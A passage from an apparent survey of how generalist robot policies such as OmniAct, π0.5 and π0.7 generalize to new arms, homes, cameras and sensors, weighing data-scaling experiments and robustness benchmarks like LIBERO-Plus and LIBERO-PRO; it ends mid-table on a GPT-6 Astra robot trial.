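Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, withheld whole bodies. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, worked mainly in simulation, where they could make new robots by the thousand:

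1. A program generates a robot arm from a random number. The number determines the arm's joints and how far they turn, the shape and weight of each part, and the strength of the motors.
2. The program discards arms that collide with themselves, which is 84.4% of them. It then discards arms that can't reach a set of typical grasping positions, which is 97.5% of the rest. About 4 in every 1,000 arms survive both checks.
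3. A planner tries two tasks with each surviving arm in random simulated scenes. The researchers keep the successful attempts, which are a little over a third of the total.

The resulting dataset has 1,029,605 successful attempts by 800,196 arms, fewer than the one million manipulators in the paper's title. The tasks are picking up, opening, and closing objects, and three versions of moving an object to a given place.

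OmniAct, the policy trained on these attempts, is small, with 400 million weights. Besides the camera images and the instruction, it receives the position and direction of movement of every joint, measured relative to each camera. These inputs describe a new arm exactly, so the network doesn't have to infer how long the arm is or which way its elbow bends. To supply them, engineers need to know the arm's dimensions and exactly where the cameras are.

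The main test consisted of 2,000 episodes with familiar kinds of task, but with arms and scenes that were absent from training. OmniAct succeeded in 63.0% of the episodes within 500 steps. A version of π0.5 trained for one common research arm, the Franka, succeeded in 17.8%, which is unsurprising given how unfamiliar the test arms were. The best competing model reached 57.9%. It was trained on the same simulated attempts as OmniAct but without the joint descriptions, so most of OmniAct's success seems to come from the data. When the researchers trained OmniAct on an eighth of the arms, its success rate fell by 26.8 percentage points. Fewer arms also meant fewer recorded attempts, so we can't tell how much of this fall came from the loss of variety.

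The team also tested GPT-6 Astra on three of the six task families. It stopped there because of the cost in tokens.

| Success rate (%) | Steps allowed | Picking up | Moving to a place | Opening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 200 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 500 | 44.8 | 26.7 | 44.8 | 41.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,000 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 65.5 | 54.8 |
| OmniAct | 200 | 58.7 | 22.0 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
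| OmniAct | 500 | 70.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.7 |

When both had 500 steps, OmniAct led Astra by 23.6 points. Astra's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 73 episodes, which would give a standard error of nearly 6 points, but a gap that large is still unlikely to be luck. The 9.9-point difference when Astra had twice as many steps is much less certain. Astra gained from the extra steps because it kept retrying with different approaches.

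OmniAct had trained in this simulator, on these kinds of task, with hundreds of thousands of other random arms, while Fan and colleagues gave Astra no such training. The specialised policy, OmniAct, is still better here. But Astra's 41.1% is arguably more striking as a measure of how a model copes without data from the target domain, because Astra's training was probably much further from the test.

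### From simulated arms to real ones

Fan and colleagues then tested OmniAct on two real arms without fine-tuning. Each policy had to move an object to a given place from 20 starting arrangements per arm. On a Franka, OmniAct succeeded 14 of 20 times. Policies that had trained on real Franka data did about as well, and DreamZero did best with 15. OmniAct's training data did not include a Franka, but one of the random arms in it was very similar, so the Franka was hardly a new body for OmniAct.

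The other arm, an OpenYAM, was a harder test. It was shorter than about 99% of the training arms, had weaker motors than nearly all of them, and used a type of gripper that no policy had trained on. OmniAct succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. MolmoAct2, a policy with a version trained on real YAM arms, succeeded in 7. With so few trials, the difference could be luck.

The policy that had OmniAct's training data but no joint descriptions is a more informative comparison. It was only 5.1 points behind OmniAct on the simulated arms and succeeded 11 times on the Franka, but it failed all 20 times on the OpenYAM. Fan and colleagues suggest that training on many bodies is enough for a new body that resembles them, and that an explicit description becomes important near the edge of the training range. This fits the HoloBrain-0.5 result, but the evidence for the edge of the range comes from a single arm.

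### New strategies or familiar skills

Ai and colleagues make a stronger claim about π0.7, which is that it discovers ways of working that suit the new body. They give two examples:

- To put shirts in a bag, people steering the small robot held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other. π0.7 used a single UR5e arm to pick up the shirts and place them in the bag.
- To fold a shirt, people steering the small robot usually tilted the gripper as it approached the cloth. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 pointed the gripper straight down, which suits the way those arms are mounted.

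In both cases π0.7 moved differently from the small robot, and a policy that could only copy the small robot's movements would probably have failed. But π0.7 may have taken the goal from one robot's data and the movement from another's. The UR5e in the bagging test had only one arm, so it could not use the two-armed method. Picking something up and putting it down is also among the most common skills in robot datasets, and the company had already recorded UR5e arms putting a pouch in a backpack.

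The downward grip is a better example, because a tilted grip was at least possible. Ai and colleagues compare it with how people gripped shirts when steering the small robot. To decide whether it was new, we would also need to know how the UR5e arms gripped other objects in their training data. If people usually steered those arms with the gripper pointing down, π0.7 combined a folding sequence from one robot with a grip from another. The paper doesn't include that comparison, and Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may generalise mainly by "remixing" its training data.

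OmniAct also moved differently depending on which arm it controlled. When an object was far from the base, it reached down from above with the OpenYAM, but with the shorter-reaching Lite6 it approached from the side, with the gripper angled about 20 degrees from the table. It sometimes used the OpenYAM's long last section to swing an object across to a nearby container without lifting it first.

The swinging movement has a fairly direct explanation in the training data. The planner that produced the data tried grasps at random angles and could use any that the arm could reach. A short arm's successful attempts would therefore include side grasps on distant objects, and the network could learn how the best angle depends on the arm's reach. Fan and colleagues call the movement "plausibly a side-effect of our data generation method". Applying this relationship to a real arm missing from the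 data is still useful generalization, but the network learned the relationship from hundreds of thousands of worked examples.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the next robot. A policy that recombines skills should succeed only if one of its recorded movements suits the new body, while a policy that invents strategies could succeed even if none does. Physical Intelligence could test this by removing from the training data every example of a UR5e arm gripping downward, retraining π0.7 and checking whether it still picks up the shirt that way.

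## Experiments that vary the training data

The most direct way to find out what a policy's skill depends on is to change its training data, retrain it and test it again. This is expensive with a large model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and related fields, notes that controlled studies of scaling remain rare. Changing one thing at a time is also hard. A company that records twice as many hours usually also visits more homes and tries more tasks, so you can't tell from a curve of success against hours which of these helped.

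### More places or more demonstrations

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effects of the number of places and the number of demonstrations separately. Each policy was trained on one task, so none was a generalist, but later studies have examined much the same question in generalists. People used hand-held grippers to record demonstrations of two tasks, pouring water into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded each task in 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each and about 120 demonstrations per place. The team trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 places, using different shares of the demonstrations, and tested each policy on new objects in eight new places.

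Testers scored every step of the task, and a perfect attempt earned a total of 1. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law in the number of training places, N:

1 − score = β · N^α

Here β and α are constants fitted to the results, and α is negative. Under such a law, each doubling of N removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. Lin, Hu and colleagues predict from their fit that the mouse policy would score 0.99 with data from 1,191 places, each with its own mouse. With 32 places it scored 0.933. Reducing the shortfall from 0.067 to 0.01 with about 37 times as many places implies an α of about −0.53, so each doubling would remove about 30% of the remaining shortfall.

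The team left this prediction for others to check, and there are reasons to doubt it. The fit uses six points, and the formula lets the shortfall shrink towards zero. Lin, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some error may remain however much data they add, but they had too few points to estimate how much. If the gripper couldn't hold 2% of mice, for example, the score might never reach 0.99.

More demonstrations from the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. The team then used the same approach for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places.

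These results also depended on data from outside robotics. The policies used an image-processing network pretrained on a large collection of pictures. When the same network started from random weights, the water-pouring policy scored 0.03 instead of 0.90. Data from 32 places was enough to teach a movement to a network that could already recognise objects, but not enough to teach object recognition as well.

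*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in robots navigating unfamiliar places in four countries. Extra data from the same locations soon stopped helping, while doubling the number of training locations cut failures by about 15%. At that rate, halving the failures takes about 19 times as many locations.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment on a generalist policy that controls wheeled, two-armed robots. They trained versions of it on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and set the length of training so that each version used the same number of unique samples. Any improvement came from the range of locations rather than the amount of data. They tested the robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from the training data, where each robot had to make a bed, put laundry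 away, move dishes to the sink and store items in a drawer. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

For comparison, the team trained another version on data from the test rooms. The version trained on data from 104 other locations did about as well on these jobs. This is some of the best evidence that variety in training data can make up for missing data. But the robot and the kinds of job stayed the same, so it is evidence only about new homes. The comparison model also made mistakes, so matching it does not mean succeeding every time.

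All these versions had first trained on data from other robots. Without that stage, the policy did much worse, even when it trained on data from the test rooms. Physical Intelligence's web post *π0.5* (2025) reports the effect of removing one source of data at a time from the full model's training. The task was to put a named object where it belonged.

| Success rate (%) | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
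|---|---|---|
| All the data | 83 | 94 |
| No web images and text | 82 | 74 |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67 | 49 |
| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 57 | 31 |

Web data made a clear difference only with unfamiliar kinds of object, probably because the model learned from it what they look like. Data from fixed arms in other homes mattered most, even though the test used a different robot. The full model did better with unfamiliar kinds of object than with familiar ones, which suggests that the two sets of objects weren't equally hard, so comparing numbers within a column is safer. Removing a source also leaves less data overall, so these removals, unlike the experiment on locations, don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

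### Removing the most varied data

Ai and colleagues separated the effect of data variety from that of data quantity for π0.7. They trained one version without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. They then tested both on some of the short tasks for which the company had collected no data, such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan. The version without the varied data did much worse on all of them.

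Other systems provide some similar evidence. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on a large collection of first-person videos of people at work, cites a result from RT-1, an earlier Google robot policy. Removing a quarter of RT-1's training tasks, which supplied only 3% of the data, hurt generalization as much as removing up to 49% of the data. *RynnValue* (2026) tested a model that estimates how far a robot is from finishing a task. Adding new tasks kept reducing the model's errors on unseen tasks, but adding more episodes of the same tasks stopped helping almost immediately. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) suggests that, for models that locate what to click or drag on a screen, the variety of tasks may matter at least as much as the amount of data.

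Not every study has found a benefit from more varied data. *HubEgo-100K* also cites work by Long and colleagues, who kept the dataset at 200,000 clips and found no consistent gain from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a small study with a real UR5 arm, more varied datasets did not directly lead to stable behaviour when the policy controlled the robot.

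The π0.7 result also has more than one possible explanation. Suppose only a few dozen episodes in the dataset show a robot wiping something. Removing the varied 20% of the data would probably remove most of those episodes, while removing a random 20% would leave about four fifths of them. The robot may then fail to wipe the headphones because it has lost the few relevant examples, rather than because it has lost variety in general.

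In a separate experiment on data quality, the π0.7 team ranked its demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and neatness, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. It trained two models on each set, one with labels describing how well each episode went and one without. The models with labels kept improving as the team added lower-quality demonstrations, but those without labels could get worse.

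The task was familiar, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer. But it suggests that developers can add variety by including clumsier recordings, as long as those are labeled.

### When a dataset consists of separate fragments

Policies trained on a large and varied collection of pooled datasets can still learn to rely on the wrong cues. The projects that contributed to the Open X-Embodiment dataset mostly had their own rooms, camera positions and tasks, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene instead of the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on this collection in a simulated environment, and all three tried to pick up a Coke can when told to "put the spoon on the towel".

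The spoon task appears in one part of the collection and the can task only in another. The policies had apparently learned to infer the task from how the scene looked and ignore the instruction. Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on features that happen to accompany the right action but don't determine it.

They give a mathematical account of why fragments cause this. Let u stand for whatever should determine the action, such as the instruction, and v for whatever shouldn't, such as the camera angle. They measure the connection between the two by

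Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one value gives about the other. The result is 0 if the camera angle gives no clue to the task, and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or camera angles in common, it works out as

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

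where C is the total entropy of the tasks and camera angles within each dataset.

Suppose one laboratory films a robot picking up a cup, always from the left, and another films a robot picking up a plate, always from the right. Nothing varies within either dataset, so C is 0 and Ī is 1, and a network can choose the correct action from the camera angle alone. If each laboratory adds a different second object and films it as often as the first, C rises to 2 and Ī falls to 0.67. If both add the same object instead, such as a bowl, the first formula gives an Ī of 0.4. The combined data then has three kinds of object instead of four, but the bowl weakens the shortcut more because a view from the left no longer rules out every object filmed from the right.

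Xing and colleagues tried this on a real arm. They fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0 on two objects, each filmed from only one of two cameras, and then swapped the cameras:

| Fine-tuning data | Success after the swap | Degree of shortcut (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera angle each | 20% | 0.6 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both angles | 75% | 0 |
| The same two objects, plus computer-generated views from the other angle | 55% | 0.15 |

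These rates are consistent with 20 trials per row. If so, both data fixes probably helped, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The generated views have the advantage of needing no new demonstrations. The team also used software to swap objects between the recorded scenes, which reduced reliance on the shortcut in simulation and on a real robot.

In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles in the training data from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own angle. A small vision-language-action model's (VLA's) success on new pairings of task and angle fell to zero, because the angle now identified the task exactly. The number of homes or camera angles is therefore a poor measure of a dataset. The tasks also have to vary within each home, and the same tasks have to recur across homes.

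These experiments were small. Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts large policies rely on, or try their remedies on all of Open X-Embodiment. π0.7 can also clear a table backwards, which shows that a policy can learn to follow an instruction against a strong pattern in its data.

### GEN-0's scaling curves

Generalist AI has published curves for a much larger dataset. According to its November 2025 post *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company trained its GEN-0 models on 270,000 hours of object handling in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. By comparison, π0.5 had about 400 hours from the type of robot used in its tests, plus data from other robots. All the GEN-0 figures are the company's own.

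Generalist AI pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then trained them further on 16 sets of tasks and measured how well they predicted the next action in recordings held back from training. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error and D is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data. D_c and α are constants the company fits for a given set of tasks. Models with 6 or 7 billion weights kept improving as training went on, while models with 1 billion weights stopped improving early. A model may therefore stop improving because it is too small, even when a larger one could still learn more from the same data.

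Lin, Hu and colleagues found that prediction error often did not reflect how well policies performed on real robots, so they ran more than 15,000 real-robot trials. Generalist AI also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and reports that more pretraining led to higher success rates. But the policies in those comparisons had at least 5.6 hours of data for the task being tested, and the best success rates, up to 99%, came with over 550 hours. The tests show that pretraining makes fine-tuning more effective, but they don't show that GEN-0 can do a new task without fine-tuning. The company did measure prediction error on one task it had withheld completely, but it gives no success rate for that task.

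Generalist AI also says that "data quality and diversity matters more than sheer volume". Its published table only weakly supports this. The table compares models pretrained on eight datasets, and for each group of test tasks the best and worst prediction errors are within 5% of each other. On the tasks meant to test generalization, the lowest error came from a dataset of specific tasks, not from any of the "do-anything" datasets. On a second measure, which compares the range of actions a model generates with the recorded action, a mixture of broader data did best. The table doesn't give dataset sizes, so readers can't use it to compare the effects of variety and volume.

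### Whether variety closes the gap or moves the boundary

One reading of these experiments is that a policy trained on varied enough data learns what all kitchens have in common, and can then work in new ones. A more cautious reading is that more varied data leaves fewer kitchens that are unlike any in the training data, and the policy still fails in those. The π0.5 experiment fits both readings, because a hundred homes are a reasonable sample of ordinary homes and the test rooms were ordinary too.

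The two readings differ more when the training data vary in one respect and the test varies in another. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared practice on one object in eight scenes with practice on eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scene worked better by 6.6 percentage points in unseen scenes, while varying the object worked better by 9.4 points on unseen objects. With one training method, practice on only one or four objects left the policy worse on new objects than it had been before. Varying the objects was more effective overall, so some of the benefit did extend to other kinds of novelty, but each kind of variety helped most with the same kind of novelty.

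This favours the cautious reading, as does the difference between π0.7's results on seen and unseen tasks. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes a broader test that would keep the number of samples fixed while varying how many people, places and objects they come from. The test would measure success separately on new objects, new environments, new tasks and new combinations of task and environment. If adding places improved performance on new tasks as well as in new environments, that would suggest that policies learn something more general from varied data.

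Varying the training data can greatly widen the range of conditions a policy handles, with modest effort, when the missing conditions are common. Rare conditions are harder to cover. Black, Brown and colleagues report that π0.5 had persistent trouble in some homes with unfamiliar drawer handles or with cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. Suppose one home in 500 has a particular awkward handle. A random sample of 104 homes has only a 19% chance of including it, while a sample of 1,191 has a 91% chance. Homes have many such oddities, each rare, which may be partly why doubling the number of training places removes only a fraction of the remaining failures.

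## Tests with changed cameras, sensors and data formats

An awkward drawer handle is a new object seen through the usual cameras. The cameras themselves can also change, and so can the other sensors or the form in which their readings reach the policy. For the table-clearing arm, this can happen in three ways:

- Somebody knocks the camera, or the sun goes down. The policy still receives a colour image where it expects one, but the picture is different.
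- An engineer fits a force sensor to the wrist. The policy has never had force readings and has no input for them.
- A software update reports joint angles in degrees instead of radians. The elbow reading jumps from 0.30 to 17, although the arm hasn't moved.

One line of conversion code can exactly undo a change in data format, if someone knows about the change. Researchers have tested changed cameras far more than changed sensors or data formats.

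### Moved cameras and altered lighting

Most of these tests modify LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for one robot arm, with 50 demonstrations of each. Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO now often succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test scenes are almost the same as the training scenes. *ManipScope* (2026) reports that in one group of ten tasks, the target object is always in one of two positions. A policy can therefore learn to associate an object's name with a position, without learning what the object looks like.

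*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, changing one of seven things at a time. Some variants move the fixed camera up to twice as far away or swing it around the scene by 15 degrees or more. The table gives results for three policies from that paper and for a model from *One View, One Action* (2026). The three older policies succeeded 94–97% of the time on unmodified LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method.

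| Success rate (%) after a change to | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | π0 | One View, One Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera's position or angle | 56.4 | 10.4 | 13.8 | 75.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9 | 38.7 | 6.0 | 88.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 70.5 | 58.8 | 84.8 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 76.8 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Background | 93.3 | 93.6 | 81.4 | 95.9 |
| Image noise or blur | 75.8 | 49.9 | 79.0 | 90.1 |
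| Layout of objects | 74.2 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 89.4 |

Moving a camera hurts performance more than dimming the light because it changes where everything appears in the image. A policy may have learned to reach a certain way when a cup appears at a certain spot in the image, but after the camera moves, that spot corresponds to a different place on the table. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the gripper, so moving the fixed camera doesn't affect its view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43–67% of trials. With every camera blacked out, success fell to nearly zero.

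*One View, One Action* compares movements expressed relative to the fixed camera with movements expressed relative to the wrist. Each type works better than the other when its own reference point has not changed. In one version of the model, wrist-based movements succeeded 70.0% of the time after the fixed camera had moved, against 50.2% for camera-based ones. After a change to the arm's starting pose, wrist-based movements succeeded 58.8% of the time, against 80.3% for camera-based ones.

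Training on many viewpoints also helps a lot. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied episodes, which raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which renders the same moment from two cameras and trains the policy to choose the same action for both. A policy trained only with the normal camera succeeded in 16.8% of trials with moved cameras. Training on the paired images without requiring matching actions raised this to 79.8%, and adding that requirement raised it to 87.2%. These are good engineering results, but moved cameras are no longer a new kind of input for a policy trained on them.

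### Policies that ignore the instruction

In the LIBERO-Plus tests, rewording the instruction lowered success rates less than moving the camera did, but two further tests suggest that one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, largely ignored the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success rate on object-picking tasks hardly changed. They then changed both the instruction and the goal, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the policy usually still picked up the original object.

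*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in an extreme case of shortcut learning. A policy told to pick up the salad dressing made nearly the same movement when the researchers replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd". It also made the grasping movement after they removed the bottle, closing its gripper on air.

Zhou and colleagues also measured success after swapping the positions of objects and after changing the task in the same scene. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on both. π0.5 scored between 8% and 38% with swapped positions, depending on the group of tasks, and about 1% with changed tasks.

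The last figure may understate π0.5's ability. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out that LIBERO-PRO's software takes each instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A policy tested this way receives the old instruction and then fails for not achieving the new goal. They couldn't establish which published scores this affected. They cite an independent rerun, reported in an online discussion, in which π0.5's success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% when it received the new instruction. That is still low, but it shows that π0.5 doesn't always ignore its instructions. The tests with blank and nonsense instructions don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that some policies ignore instructions.

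### How 2026 models score

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus than OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 69.6% in 2025. *One View, One Action* reports a total of 88.1%, and *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on a world action model, reports 87.8%. The models have different weaknesses. ΔWAM succeeds 96.2% of the time with a changed starting pose but only 60.9% with a moved camera. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) does better with moved cameras (77.2%) than with changed lighting (53.5%), the reverse of the usual pattern. Small differences between papers mean little, because π0.5 scores about 77% in one paper and 86% in another.

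A high overall score on LIBERO-Plus may not require much generalization. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes a method that learns no control policy. At each step, it finds the 13 demonstration moments most similar to the current one, based on the images, the arm's position, the instruction and the recent past, and carries out a weighted average of the movements that followed them. On a sample of 420 LIBERO-Plus variants, it succeeded 82.4% of the time, beating seven of nine VLAs. π0.5 scored 85.5% on the same sample, and with so few variants the difference could be chance. Most LIBERO-Plus tasks are close enough to a demonstration for averaging demonstrated movements to work, so a score of 80% shows tolerance of altered images more than an ability to work out new movements.

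LIBERO-PRO's tests with swapped objects and changed tasks are harder to pass by copying. The table compares π0.5 with Singh and Kanjilal's RageVLA and with a reasoning model from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) that was trained to control a robot.

| Success rate (%) on LIBERO-PRO | π0.5 | RageVLA | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different task, same scene | 1 (26 in the rerun) | 52 | 57 |
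| Positions of objects swapped | 21 | 59 | 58 |
| Instruction reworded | 96 | 93 | 73 |
| Objects look different | 96 | 72 | 60 |

Both newer models do far better in the first two rows and worse in the last. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports a similar improvement, with its model averaging 45% over changed tasks and swapped positions, compared with 11% for π0.5. Part of π0.5's lead in the lower rows may come from memorised movements, which are still correct when the instruction is reworded or a bowl changes colour.

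RageVLA has only 0.21 billion weights, so size doesn't explain its results. Singh and Kanjilal generated about 130,000 training episodes with objects and furniture in random places, and gave the policy a list of the objects and their positions. To check that it used the list, they shuffled the positions in it without changing the camera images. Success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though the objects were in their usual places, so a memorised movement would have worked.

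RageVLA's training data varied in layout, room, table surface and wording, but not in the colour or texture of the objects. On LIBERO's long tasks, RageVLA scored 45% when objects looked different, while π0.5 scored 92%. As in the earlier experiments on training data, varying some features did not make the policy robust to changes in others. RageVLA's object detector also recognises only the types of object found in LIBERO, so the policy could not locate a new type without further training.

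*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does better still, scoring above 95% on LIBERO-PRO with its weights unchanged. Before the test, the model studied the available training material and wrote notes and programs for its own use. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. LIBERO-PRO is therefore close to solved for a system with that much preparation and time, but not for VLAs that respond in a fraction of a second.

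### Changes that the cameras can't see

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the hardware, whereas in LIBERO-Plus the arm still carries out its commands correctly. Its 11 changes include a different lens, a worn gripper pad, a control loop that runs too fast or too slowly, and a calibration error that rotates every movement command. Across eight VLAs, success fell from 93.2% with normal hardware to 76.7% at the middle of five severity levels and 50.9% at the highest. Moving the fixed camera to a new mount reduced success the most.

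A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus's altered images beat the original with moved cameras, by 78.7% to 59.0%, but did no better with rotated commands (66.3% against 67.3%). The images look normal when the calibration is wrong, so training on altered images doesn't help.

A different form of command did help. OpenVLA-OFT outputs changes in position, such as "two centimetres to the right", whereas X-VLA outputs the position the gripper should reach. X-VLA succeeded 96.8% of the time with rotated commands, almost its normal rate. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting any remaining error, while errors in a series of small movements add up. But no design was robust to every change. With a moved camera, X-VLA was among the worst, succeeding 29.5% of the time.

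*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 kinds of disturbance, including delayed commands and missing joint readings. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm on average, cutting the policies' success rates to about a third of normal. A policy can also fail suddenly as a disturbance gets stronger. With motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate at the mild level, 36% at the medium level and under 1% at the strong level.

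Some policies also depended heavily on readings from the arm. When these were missing at the strongest setting, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 7% of its normal level, while π0.5 did about as well as under the mildest setting. The OpenVLA-OFT result is hard to reconcile with LIBERO-RIG, in which Cui and colleagues fully corrupted the reported position of the gripper and the policy still did as well as usual on one group of tasks. The two benchmarks may differ in which readings they alter and what the policy receives instead. This hasn't been settled, so a policy with working cameras may still need its joint sensors.

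### Adding a sensor

All these policies still receive the kinds of input they were built for. A new sensor raises a more basic problem, because a trained network has a fixed set of inputs. Suppose the first layer for the table-clearing arm takes eight joint readings, written as a list x, and computes

h = W x

where W is a table of trained weights with one column for each reading. A wrist sensor that reports six forces and torques, s, has no columns in W. Engineers can add a second table of weights, V:

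h = W x + V s

Before training, if V's weights start at zero, the policy ignores the sensor and behaves exactly as before. If they start at random values, the force readings disturb every decision. V becomes useful only through training on examples in which the force reading helps determine the right action, such as when a peg has caught on the edge of a hole.

The Octo Model Team (2024) designed *Octo*, an early open generalist policy, to make new types of input easier to add. Each type has its own small encoder, which turns it into tokens for a shared network. Engineers can add an encoder without rebuilding the rest. The team added force and torque readings for a peg-insertion task and fine-tuned the policy on about 100 demonstrations. It then succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 10% for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. The earlier training therefore helped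 on a robot with an extra sensor, but the comparison does not measure how much the force readings helped, and the policy still needed demonstrations that included them.

Even with demonstrations, a policy may learn to rely on its cameras and neglect the new sensor. *Beyond Sight* (Jones, Mees and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking touch and sound to language, which the policy has already learned something about. The researchers collected about 27,000 episodes on a robot arm with touch sensors and a microphone, and fine-tuned Octo with two extra training goals, matching sensor readings with descriptions of how an object feels or sounds and producing such descriptions. The method raised success rates by over 20% compared with the alternatives they tried, and the robot could follow requests that combined senses, such as looking for an object by colour and feel. However, the policy learned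 to link the new readings to language only by training on thousands of episodes recorded with the sensors attached.

Tang and Ha (2021) took a different approach in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*. They built a small network that doesn't need its inputs in any particular order. Every input channel goes through an identical copy of the same encoder, which also receives the agent's last action and keeps a memory of that channel. The network then combines the results in a weighted sum:

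m = Σ_i α_i v_i

Here v_i is the encoder's output for channel i, and α_i is the weight the network gives it. Shuffling the channels leaves m unchanged because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The sum can also have any number of terms. The network has to infer what each channel measures from how that channel's values respond to the agent's actions.

In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Tang and Ha's agent kept working without further training after they shuffled its five readings, and even after they mixed in five channels of pure noise. The method is impressive for handling swapped cables, but much less useful for handling a new sensor. The agent could identify the cart's speed in an unexpected place because it had learned to use that reading during training. It had never learned to use a force reading, so it could probably do no better than treat one as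 noise. The experiments were also limited to small simulated control tasks and simple games, and the network's outputs stayed in a fixed order.

### Familiar data in another format

Generalist robot policies mostly rely on people to write converters for new data formats. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this work unusually clearly. It combines 30,110 hours of recordings from 22 kinds of robot and converts every robot's movements into the same list of 31 numbers, with zeros for any part the robot lacks. The model takes three camera views. If a dataset has more, the software drops the less common ones, and if it has fewer, it repeats the main view. *PrimeSim* leaves out data from many-fingered hands and walking robots to keep the format simple.

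PrimeSim is a simulator, not a policy. It takes a robot's actions and generates video of what the cameras would show. But a policy can be trained in such a simulator, and the simulator's errors with an unfamiliar data source can then cause the policy to learn the wrong actions.

The team tested PrimeSim on XVLA, a dataset withheld from training. The robot was a familiar type, but the cameras, their positions, the room and the clothes it handled were different. Image fidelity was 3.97 decibels lower than on new episodes from a familiar dataset, or about two and a half times the squared error per pixel. Without fine-tuning, PrimeSim moved the arms accurately, but the cloth drifted from what the actions should have produced once there was a lot of contact. After 200 small training steps on the new data, PrimeSim recovered most of the lost fidelity.

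The figure of 3.97 decibels is rough because the comparison uses eight short clips from each dataset, and some videos are harder to predict than others. People had also put XVLA's data through the same kind of conversion as the training data, so the test measures the effect of new cameras and scenes but not of a new data format.

Policies have had more trouble with a new simulator. *Developing a Simulation Platform for the Benchmarking of Generalist Robot Policies* (Jacobs, 2025) tested Octo, RT-1-X and OpenVLA without fine-tuning in a simulator built with the Unity game engine, and they generally couldn't do the tasks. After fine-tuning, Octo reached high success rates on some of the tasks. The images, camera positions and conventions for describing movement can all differ in a new simulator, so the failure has no single clear cause.

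### Frontier agents on unfamiliar robots

A frontier agent can read a new robot's description or a new sensor's readings as text without retraining, so it might avoid much of this work by writing the converter itself.

The real-robot trials in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* provide the best direct evidence. Astra controlled eight robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid, without demonstrations or training for any of them. People wrote notes for each robot on details such as the available commands, joint limits and camera positions. For some robots, the notes also included advice on the task, such as where to grip.

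| Task | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
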